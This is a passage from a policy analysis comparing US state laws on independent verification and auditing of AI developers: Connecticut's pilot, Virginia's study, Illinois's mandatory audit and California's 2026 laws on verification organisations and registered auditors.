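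An organisation must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, for example to its training data. If a developer retrained its medicines chatbot, or moved it from a general website to a hospital's patient app, Dosewatch would have to reassess it and, if necessary, suspend the verification in the meantime. Developers that update their models every few weeks could find this burdensome, depending largely on which updates an organisation treated as material. The Act leaves most of that judgement to the organisation.

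### What verification is worth in court

Section 47 lets a court admit a developer's verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the suit concerns a harm or risk within the scope the state approved. The verification is inadmissible in any enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency, where it also cannot support a presumption, an inference or a defence.

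If the passer-by whose foot was under the excavator when its software failed in heavy rain sued in Connecticut, the developer could tell the jury that an approved organisation had verified the software for the risk of hitting people. The passer-by could respond with the records showing almost no tests in rain, and the jury would weigh the two. Section 47 gives the developer no rebuttable presumption, so the passer-by would only have to prove what ordinary negligence law requires.

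The developer may gain little from this, because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed SB 813. The Act's main benefit to developers may be to settle in advance some arguments about whether a jury can hear about the verification.

The bar on using verification against the state hurts developers, since a company facing the attorney general might otherwise offer its verification as a sign of good faith. But the bar also prevents a lenient private verifier from weakening a public prosecution.

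The evidence rule also fits poorly with the pilot's scope. The pilot lets organisations verify models against data privacy harms, but someone who sues over leaked medical records will often not be claiming personal injury or property damage. The developer could not use the verification in such a suit, or in a privacy case brought by the attorney general. It would need another reason to pay for a privacy check, such as demand from customers.

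A developer loses the benefit of the rule if it:

- acted in a wilful, wanton or reckless manner
- materially misrepresented information to the organisation
- failed to carry out any corrective action that the organisation required

Ohio's bill has a similar list, but it requires the injured person to show by clear and convincing evidence that the misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury. Connecticut's Act requires neither that standard of proof nor that causal link. If the organisation had told the excavator's developer to fix a fault in the reversing alarm and the developer had not done so, the developer would apparently lose the use of its verification in the rain case as well, although the alarm had nothing to do with the accident.

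The Act withdraws "the provisions of subdivision (1)" from a developer that misbehaves, but that subdivision contains both the permission to use the evidence in private suits and the ban on using it against the state. Read literally, the clause would free a reckless developer from the ban. OLR reads it as making the evidence inadmissible, and a court would probably agree, since the literal reading would reward misconduct.

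Recklessness could also cause trouble at trial. It may be one of the main issues in dispute, yet the judge might have to rule on it before the jury could hear about the verification. The Act sets no procedure or standard of proof for that ruling.

### How an organisation can lose its approval

The commissioner may suspend or revoke an organisation's approval after determining that:

- its verification process is ineffective or misleading, for example because it did not test against its own metrics and targets
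- it has broken a condition or requirement of the pilot
- it is not an independent third party
- a model it verified has caused the type of harm that its programme was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in its methods, standards or processes
- its continued participation would not be in the public interest

The commissioner can always choose whether to revoke, whereas Ohio's bill generally makes revocation mandatory. The harm-based ground for revocation is also narrower than Ohio's, which applies even if the verifier's methods were not deficient.

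Connecticut's approach makes more sense for risks that testing cannot eliminate. If people received ten million answers about doses from a verified chatbot in a year, Dosewatch's limit would allow up to 1,000 dangerous ones. A single poisoning would therefore not show that Dosewatch had done its job badly. The commissioner would need to find out whether the tests had a serious gap, such as no questions about children's doses. This is fairer to the organisation, but the department may lack the expertise or money to investigate.

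The Act does not specify what happens to an organisation's existing verifications if the organisation loses approval. It also does not address lawsuits that outlast the pilot. A person injured in early 2031 might not reach trial until well after the pilot ends on March 31, and it is unclear whether the developer's verification would still be admissible.

### What an evaluation could measure by the end of 2028

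The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, in consultation with the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy. The institute develops the evaluation criteria and methods and must report the results to the legislature's consumer protection committee by January 31, 2029. The department therefore helps evaluate a programme it runs, although the institute's role makes the evaluation somewhat more independent.

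The evaluation is due fifteen months after section 47 takes effect, but verified models will have been in use for much less time by then. The department must first design an application form and review applications. The organisations it approves must then recruit developers and test their models. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps.

Suppose the department approves its first organisations in April 2028, six months after the start. If they take three months to sign up developers and another three to run tests, the first verified models would appear in October. The evaluators would then have at most three months of data, and they would need part of that time to write up their findings.

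The Act lists criteria that the institute may take into account. On the schedule above, the evidence for them would vary a great deal.

| Possible criterion | Likely evidence by December 2028 |
|---|---|
| Structure and implementation | Application records, staff time, delays and costs |
| Industry participation | Number and type of developers that joined |
| Effectiveness of the verification standards | Test results, faults found and corrections made |
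| Whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm | Test scores, but very few data on injuries |
| Effect on innovation and economic growth | Almost none |

Injuries are the most important outcome and would be the hardest to assess. For example, a group of models might cause an average of four injuries in three months without verification and two with it. But even if verification had no effect, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer injuries, assuming that injuries happen independently, so an evaluator who counted two could not tell whether the pilot had worked.

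A longer trial would reduce this problem, but developers would still choose whether to take part, and those that volunteer may already be more careful than the rest. Their models could cause fewer injuries even if the organisations' tests were worthless, and the Act does not require a comparison group.

The number of developers that take part could be the pilot's most useful early result. Supporters of the bills in California and Ohio argued that developers need legal protection in return for volunteering, and Connecticut offers them only a limited rule of evidence. If many developers joined anyway, the case for a strong presumption would be weaker. Low participation would be harder to interpret, because developers might have stayed away for other reasons, such as the cost, the pilot's late start or reluctance to open their records. The institute could learn more by interviewing developers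 that declined.

The institute could also test the verifiers by asking two organisations to assess the same model without seeing each other's results, or by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they find. These tests would take weeks or months rather than years and would show whether a verification provides much information. But they would cost money, and section 47 does not require developers to lend a model for them.

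The early deadline gives lawmakers time to extend or change the pilot before it ends. The evaluation must survey other states' laws, consider whether Connecticut should seek reciprocity with those states, and recommend legislation. By the deadline, Illinois's audit duty will have been in force for almost a year, so there may be some practical experience to compare.

The disadvantage is that the Act requires only one evaluation. The pilot will continue for another 27 months, during which the organisations should verify more models and more evidence about accidents should accumulate. The organisations must still send annual reports to the department, but no one has to formally assess the later evidence unless the legislature asks. A second evaluation in 2030 would give a better indication of whether verification prevents harm.

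### Virginia's licensing bill becomes a study

Senator Angelia Williams Graves and Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced Virginia's SB 384 and HB 797. The version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) that a Senate committee proposed on January 28 would have had the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) license IVOs. Its four requirements for each risk match those in Connecticut's Act almost word for word.

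Unlike Ohio's bill, that version offered verified products no protection in lawsuits. It also differed by covering products that an IVO had verified under methods the state later rejected. The IVO would have to decide, in consultation with VITA, whether to reassess those products, and revoke or restrict their verification where appropriate.

On February 4 the Senate Committee on Finance and Appropriations proposed a new version of the bill that replaced the licence with a study. According to Fathom, the two chambers passed the bill 84–14 and 40–0. The bill tracker FastDemocracy records that Governor Abigail Spanberger approved HB 797 on April 8.

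Virginia's law creates no IVOs and does not commit the state to having any. Fathom's announcement that Virginia had become the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation is therefore true only in a weak sense. The large majorities show support for studying the idea, but some legislators who voted for the study might oppose licensing IVOs.

The final text of HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), matches that of SB 384, which became *Chapter 426*. It directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the legislature, to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have. The commission must consider:

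- the nature and size of the risks from AI models and applications deployed in Virginia
- whether identifiable, measurable metrics exist for those risks
- existing standards for how developers and deployers should reduce them
- current methods of evaluating whether those measures work
- how other states assess whether AI meets industry standards
- what a framework would cost the state

If JCOTS recommends a framework, it must also examine whether a licensing scheme is feasible and whether VITA or another state agency could run it.

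The question about metrics is the most important, since a verifier cannot show that a risk is acceptable without some way to measure it. Connecticut expects each applicant to find a way to measure the risks it chooses, while Virginia's legislature first wants to know whether such methods exist. Virginia's approach is slower, but it avoids approving organisations before anyone knows whether their measurements are meaningful. However, a paper study may miss problems that an organisation would find as soon as it tried to test a real product.

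In 2026, Connecticut's pilot had not yet opened and Illinois's audit duty had not yet begun, so JCOTS could compare the texts of the two states' laws but not their results.

The list also omits some of the most disputed issues, such as whether verified developers should have any protection in court, who should pay the verifiers, and how to keep them independent. The commission could raise these under the general heading of feasibility, but the law does not require it to.

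### The missing report

The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, gave JCOTS only $25,000 for the study, perhaps enough for a few months of a researcher's time. The commission planned to contract with a university for research support, according to the papers for its May 6 meeting, which open with JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026). Hayes, who introduced the House bill, chairs the commission, so outside researchers could make its conclusions more credible.

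JCOTS had to send its report to the chairs of four legislative committees by November 1, 2026. No published copy had been found by early December, so its findings, if it has reached any, are unknown. The agenda for its August 5 meeting did not list the study (JCOTS, 2026). The commission's last scheduled meeting of the year was November 4, three days after the deadline. It may have finished the report late, or sent it to the committees without publishing it.

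VITA told JCOTS in May that it had about 350 staff, who work mainly on cybersecurity, infrastructure, technology policy and procurement for public bodies. Running a scheme to license private organisations to judge commercial AI products would be a very different job.

In October a state watchdog found that VITA was "falling short" in its oversight of AI (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). The watchdog criticised unclear rules and a lack of guidance on assessing AI risks. Under the January bill, VITA would have had to decide whether each applicant's definition of acceptable risk was good enough, which would be difficult for an agency that had not yet worked out how to assess such risks itself. VITA could fix those problems, or the legislature could choose another agency.

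## Illinois's mandatory annual audit

From 2028, section 10(d) of Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor each year, whereas outside assessment is voluntary under the Connecticut pilot and the Ohio and Minnesota bills. Legislators in California and New York wrote similar audit requirements into their own frontier AI bills, but none of those requirements became law.

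### Earlier audit duties in California and New York

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the most expensive models to retain an auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with safety duties much stricter than those in SB 315. Developers would have needed the ability to shut down their models, for example, and would have been barred from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon.

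SB 1047 would also have required a developer to write its safety protocol "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. The attorney general could have requested the unredacted audit report.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, could give the public a false sense of security and was not based on enough empirical evidence. None of his objections concerned the audit requirement, which failed with the rest of the bill.

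SB 53, its successor, had no audit duty when it reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee's analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill left out a key element of the report by Newsom's working group. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add annual audits starting in 2030.

The auditor would have checked whether a large developer had followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary and could have sought penalties from auditors and developers that broke the rules.

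The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that the auditing industry was immature and gave it about four years to grow. It believed governments should encourage markets that serve the public when economic forces alone do not.

The audit duty lasted about seven weeks. The same Assembly committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and prepared for a September 11 hearing, lists it among the provisions lawmakers had dropped "to address opposition concerns". They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted amendments. The analysis does not connect the audit duty to any of these groups.

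New York's audit clause is harder to trace. In its July analysis, the California committee called audits arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed. But the committee linked to an earlier print of the New York bill, so legislators may have removed the clause before they voted. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates pushed for audits in both states, but neither final law requires them.

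Other bills would also require audits, including Michigan's HB 4668. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech, who became SB 315's chief House sponsor, also introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require audits of large frontier developers and require large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans.

### Who must retain an auditor, and from when

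The Illinois duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would need an auditor from April 1. A company that already has the revenue can qualify by starting to train its first frontier model, so it might need an auditor before releasing anything.

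The Act requires developers to retain an auditor annually, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not define the period the audit must cover. The duty to write and follow a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have very little conduct to examine. The first informative reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What the auditor checks

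SB 315 requires an audit of the developer, although the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk assessments, misleading statements and redactions.

The Act's wording requires an audit of only some of the developer's obligations, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes the audit as covering all of them. Incident reporting, registration with the state and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor need not check them directly. The audit may still cover incident reporting indirectly, because each developer's framework must describe how it identifies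 and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to report every incident, hiding one would break the framework.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. For example, it would be a weakness if the sales department could overrule the safety officer about a launch, even if it had never done so.

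### Who can be an auditor

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet this test by hiring specialists. The clause does not set a minimum number of experts or expressly require any of them to work on the audit itself. However, the report must list the personnel who worked on the audit.

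The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules that accountants wrote for auditing financial statements. The Act does not define the phrase or adapt it to AI. An auditor can use those rules to plan the work and document evidence, but not to decide how many hours of testing for biological risks are enough. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a state board would have helped establish auditing standards.

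Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest." The term clearly covers shares, but whether it covers a large consulting contract with the same developer is less clear. The ban applies to the auditing firm as a whole. For individual members of the audit team, the Act requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest but does not expressly forbid them.

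A developer may keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace one whose report it disliked. An auditor that wants to be hired again therefore has some reason to be lenient, even though its fee for the current audit is safe.

### Access to evidence

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the full text of anything it published with redactions. This access is the audit's main advantage over public scrutiny. For example, if a developer redacts the part of its framework that describes the security of model weights, the auditor can still read it and check whether the developer did what it describes.

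The clause mentions materials but not the model itself, so an auditor who doubted a test result could ask for the test records but would have a weaker claim to rerun the test. That fits a compliance audit, which usually checks whether the developer ran the test it had promised.

Developers may impose security conditions on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They can require the auditor to work on their premises and sign confidentiality agreements, forbid copying or removing documents, and restrict note-taking. Some of these conditions are sensible, since an auditor's laptop holding security records would be a valuable target for thieves. But auditors normally keep evidence of how they reached their conclusions so that someone else can check the work, and a strict limit on notes would make that difficult.

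The Act has no procedure for settling disputes over access. If a developer obstructed an auditor, the auditor could refuse to sign, or could describe the obstruction in the report, which must explain the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed.

### The report and its readers

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. If the developer materially deviated from it, the auditor must describe and explain the deviations, give the developer's rationale, and include any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance. The report must also set out the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it to certify the results.

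Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

State officials can request access to the audit report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds as its public documents, so officials do not automatically see more than the public does. The audit clause gives them no right to an unredacted copy. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps because a developer volunteered one or a court ordered it.

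Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on May 11, 2026. It was more favorable to the state than the rewrite she filed eight days later, the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contains the audit clause that became law.

| | Draft of May 11 | Enacted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
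| Auditor's competence | No test | Demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety |
| Financial ties | No specific rule | No financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on the result |
| Security conditions | Not mentioned | Developer may impose them |
| Findings | Steps taken to comply; any noncompliance identified | Whether the developer substantially complied; material deviations |
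| Auditor's methods and conflicts | Not required in the report | Required in the report |
| What the state sees on request | Report with only the redactions that federal law requires | Report with the developer's permitted redactions |

Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the changes followed requests and recommendations from the emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, but does not identify who wanted each change. The changes made the auditor more credible, but also let the auditor omit small breaches from the report and let the developer withhold more of the report from the state.

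### How a weak framework could pass and a demanding one fail

The auditor compares the developer's conduct with section 10 and with the promises in the developer's own framework. Like SB 53, section 10 sets no minimum for those promises.

Consider two invented developers, Alder and Birch.

Under Alder's framework, a model counts as dangerous only if it can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. Alder's staff choose the test. Two employees question a new model for an afternoon and find that it gives detailed help with the hardest step but makes mistakes in two of the others. The model is below Alder's threshold, so the company releases it with no extra safeguards.

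Birch promises in its framework that outside biologists will test each model for 200 hours before release. It releases four models during the year. The biologists spend the full 200 hours on three of them but only 150 on the fourth, because Birch does not want to delay the launch. They find nothing dangerous in any of the four.

Alder has kept every promise, so its auditor can report that it complied. Birch has broken one by releasing a model after only 750 of the 800 promised hours of testing. Its auditor must decide whether the missing 50 hours are a material deviation and, if so, whether Birch still complied substantially. The Act defines neither term, so one auditor might accept 750 hours while another might think that releasing the model before the tests were finished broke the most important commitment in the document.

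The attorney general could also sue Birch for a civil penalty, which the law allows when a large frontier developer breaks its own framework. Alder hasn't broken its framework, so it doesn't face this penalty, although its model is probably the more dangerous of the two. A lawyer who read both reports might advise Birch to promise less next year, such as 150 hours of testing or just "appropriate testing".

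The auditor's recommendations would not help much either. Under the Act, they should cover how the developer can improve its policies and processes for ensuring compliance. An auditor could advise Birch to give its safety team control of the launch date. Advising Alder to lower its threshold would go beyond that task, though the clause does not forbid it.

The ban on misleading statements gives the audit one connection to the actual danger. Alder's transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessment and its results. If Alder wrote that the model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor could compare that statement with the employees' notes and report a breach. Alder could avoid a breach by describing the results accurately and explaining that they fell below its threshold. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

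### Can public criticism make up for this?

Supporters of this approach can reply that frameworks are public, so a biologist could read Alder's threshold and explain why help with the hardest step is already dangerous. Customers and journalists could compare it with Birch's 200 hours. If Alder weakened its framework further, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

The California working group made a version of this argument, which the California Assembly committee quoted when it proposed audits in July 2025. The group argued that once companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that departs from best practice will attract scrutiny, leading to a "race to the top". This requires verification because, without an audit, Alder could copy Birch's framework word for word and ignore it, and readers could not easily tell the two companies apart.

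How well this works depends on whether critics can pressure the developer. A hospital or a bank might refuse to buy from a company with a poor framework. But most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not Alder's customers, and its customers may care more about price and performance. Redactions also make frameworks harder to compare, and critics may find little to quote in vague ones.

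The abandoned California clauses would have addressed different parts of the problem. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, an auditor could have criticised a framework that promised only "appropriate testing" as too unclear to support conclusions about safety. The auditor would not have flagged Alder's threshold, because it is clear. Under SB 1047, an auditor might have flagged it, because the audit would have had to consider whether Alder took reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

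Judging whether the model was safe enough would have been much harder, and two competent auditors could easily have disagreed. TechNet, the technology industry group, already objects that SB 315 makes private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety compliance without established national standards or certifications. The objection has some force for phrases such as "substantially complied", but it would have more force against an audit of the model's safety. Illinois chose a question that auditors have a better chance of answering consistently, but readers can learn little about the model from a clean report.

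### No approval of auditors, and no automatic penalty

No public body approves auditors under section 10(d). The developer decides whether a firm meets the conditions and then hires it. At a committee hearing on May 13, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that he saw nothing in the first draft to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". The competence test added later addresses much of his complaint, but no public body applies it before the developer hires an auditor.

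A large frontier developer that fails to have a third party perform the required audit is liable to a civil penalty. After an audit, the attorney general could argue that it did not count because the firm was unqualified or had financial ties to the developer. The report's details about personnel, methods and conflicts of interest would be the obvious evidence. By then, however, the public might have relied on a worthless report for months.

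The Act's civil penalties for audit failures, set out in section 25, apply only to developers. A careless auditor could still lose clients or face a claim under its contract. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have let the state fine such an auditor.

An adverse report has no automatic legal effect. The developer must publish it but does not have to follow its recommendations, and can keep selling its models and releasing new ones. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the Act, and would have to prove the breach in court rather than rely on the auditor's opinion alone.

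Even so, the report should make enforcement easier. Under SB 53, an attorney general may never learn that a company has broken its framework (see the first section). In Illinois, a signed report listing the material deviations arrives every year, with the developer's redactions. The Act creates no private right to sue, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact, so someone injured by a model might also try to use a published report as evidence that the developer was careless.

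A favourable audit report gives the developer no presumption or defence in such a case. Illinois did not need to offer one as an incentive, because developers cannot decline the audit.

### Support, opposition and votes

SB 315 moved quickly after Edly-Allen filed the new text on May 11, 2026. It had been idle since April 2025, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27. Curran became a co-sponsor the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

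OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to pay for audits, testified in favour of the bill, according to Capitol News Illinois. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. It has endorsed the common framework of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for that standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState.

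The companies' support weakens the claim that the duty is unworkable, since they know what an auditor would need to see. It does not show that the audits will be strict, because a large company may have other reasons to support the duty. It can absorb the cost more easily than a smaller rival, and it may prefer one uniform duty to several different ones.

Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Most start-ups would not have to pay for one because their revenue is below the $500 million threshold. However, affiliates' revenue counts, so a start-up controlled by a richer company could exceed it. Kudon also argued that the threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows. This is likely, because the Act does not adjust the figure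 over time.

His point about consistency was stronger. His group had expected three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier AI laws, but Illinois added the audit. For a developer that operates in all three states, the audit is the largest difference between the laws.

Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab welcomed the bill in a statement to Capitol News Illinois, but called its requirements modest for a technology that its own makers seem unable to predict or control reliably. He worried that such baseline rules could become the long-term norm instead of a first step.

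### Before the first audits

From January 1, 2027, the emergency management agency will collect disclosure statements from large frontier developers under the Act and charge them fees to cover its costs. It must also set up a system for incident reports. The Act does not direct the agency to write audit standards or publish a model report, so developers and auditors may have to settle many of the details in their contracts.

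By January 1, 2029, the agency must send the governor and the legislature its first annual report, including any changes it recommends to the Act. That may be too early to learn much from the audits. If a developer retained its first auditor in the middle of 2028, officials might have had the redacted audit report for only a few weeks or still be waiting for it.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. Section 10(d) would not require them to publish the result of a voluntary trial in 2027, so a company could find and correct its weaknesses in private. Birch might discover that it cannot complete 200 hours of testing before every launch. It could then hire more biologists or write a smaller number into its framework before the first mandatory audit.

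## California's 2026 laws on verification organisations and auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that regulate AI assessors rather than AI developers. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to determine how an assessor can be designated as an independent verification organization (IVO). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from doing one type of audit.

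Illinois requires developers to be audited but leaves them to find qualified auditors. California has started with two laws about auditors, neither of which requires anyone to hire one.

### Designation and registration

SB 813 and AB 1405 both depend on the term "covered AI audit". Their chaptered texts (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the latter) define it in the same words, as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". This is a compliance audit, and it counts as covered whether or not a law requires it.

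Birch, the invented developer from the previous section, promised in its framework that outside biologists would test each model for 200 hours. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to keep such promises. If Birch hired a firm to compare the biologists' time sheets with its release dates, the firm would be conducting a covered AI audit and have to register. The biologists would probably not have to register, because they test a model, not the company's controls. They could instead apply to become an IVO, which SB 813 defines by its "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so.

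A laboratory that only tests models appears to be eligible to become an IVO, because a later clause in SB 813 provides that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register with the agency. This is not fully consistent with the requirement that an IVO be an "AI auditor", which SB 813 defines as someone who conducts covered audits.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors affected | Those that apply for designation as an IVO | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit |
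| Choice for the assessor | Voluntary | Compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
| Check on competence before approval | Yes, against published criteria | None in the statute |
| Agency's deadline | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Fees | None | Annual, up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |

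### What the agency must do under SB 813

By January 1, 2028, the agency must write application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must publish the requirements and criteria, with a notice that they are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. In writing the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether the organisation:

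- can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- stays independent of the party it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it

An IVO may charge the developer it assesses "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

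The suspension procedures must take account of departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include harm caused by a model that the IVO assessed, though such harm could be evidence of incompetence.

When the agency drafts the criteria, it must identify and consider existing standards, but it does not have to write AI safety standards itself. It must also convene working groups to advise on identifying standards and revising the procedures. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature, but the law sets no date.

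The law requires the agency to finish its rules by January 2028 but sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) incorrectly gives that date as the deadline for certifying IVOs. If the agency finished the rules on the last permitted day and then took six months to review applications, the first IVO would start work in mid-2028.

Each IVO must then send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods, describe changes in its governance or funding relevant to its independence, and update its application. The report does not have to name the models the IVO assessed or give the results.

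SB 813 includes no appropriation. The agency also cannot pay for the work with auditors' registration fees, because AB 1405 reserves those for running the registry and enforcing its rules. The money will have to come from the agency's existing budget or a later appropriation.

### How the bill changed in 2026

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI products and given developers of certified products a legal presumption of due care. On January 5, 2026, McNerney replaced the attorney general's role with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside the Government Operations Agency, according to the Senate's floor analysis. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 later that month.

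In June, McNerney moved the planned commission to the new Business and Consumer Services Agency and amended SB 813 so that it would operate only if AB 1405 also became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a July 1 hearing, described a seven-member commission that would publish standards at two levels. A minimum compliance standard would be used to determine whether an AI system met California law, and an advanced safety standard would be used to determine whether it went substantially further. IVOs would specialise in applying the advanced standard.

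The commission would have had to set criteria for judging whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of the harm. For example, a public body could have decided how many dangerous answers about doses were acceptable from a medicines chatbot.

Industry groups criticized this part of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also said the bill did not make clear whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. TechNet objected to a California-only definition of exceeding compliance because Ohio and Connecticut were writing their own. The committee's amendments gave the Legislature two of the appointments and encouraged alignment with existing audit standards.

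By the time SB 813 passed on August 30, lawmakers had removed the commission and both levels of standard, and given the remaining work to the existing Government Operations Agency. They also removed the clause that made the bill depend on AB 1405, and added one confirming that developers need not use an IVO. The Senate approved the final text 37–0.

| | January 2026 | June 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
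| Responsible body | New commission in the Government Operations Agency | New commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| State safety standards | To be set through the commission | Minimum and advanced | None; agency considers existing standards |
| Link to AB 1405 | No | Depends on its enactment | Shared definition and agency, but no dependence |

The enacted law answers many of the industry's complaints, but it does not have the state decide what is safe enough. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, had supported the June bill because the state would set the desired outcomes and independent experts would verify them. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that reliable AI tests are hard to build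 applies here because the agency will need to recognise poor benchmarks.

### What an assessment is worth without certification

The enacted law gives an IVO's assessment no special status. It does not provide for a certificate, set a pass mark or attach any consequence to failure. An IVO could design and sell its own certificate, but a buyer would be relying on the IVO's reputation and on the state's view that the IVO is competent.

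SB 813 also no longer includes the presumption of due care. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. As under Connecticut's pilot, the passer-by injured by the excavator could challenge the audit by pointing to the missing rain tests, without having to overcome a presumption.

The clause adds little to what a developer could already argue, and may mainly prevent disputes over whether the audit is relevant. But it could create a dispute over which standards give an audit this status, because the final law has no clear procedure for identifying them. Under the earlier plan for a commission to publish standards, everyone would have known which ones counted. It would help if the agency published a list.

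### Who must register as an auditor

AB 1405 requires the agency to open the registry by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, and auditors must include their registration numbers in all advertising for these audits.

To register, an auditor must supply:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
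- any relevant certifications
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods

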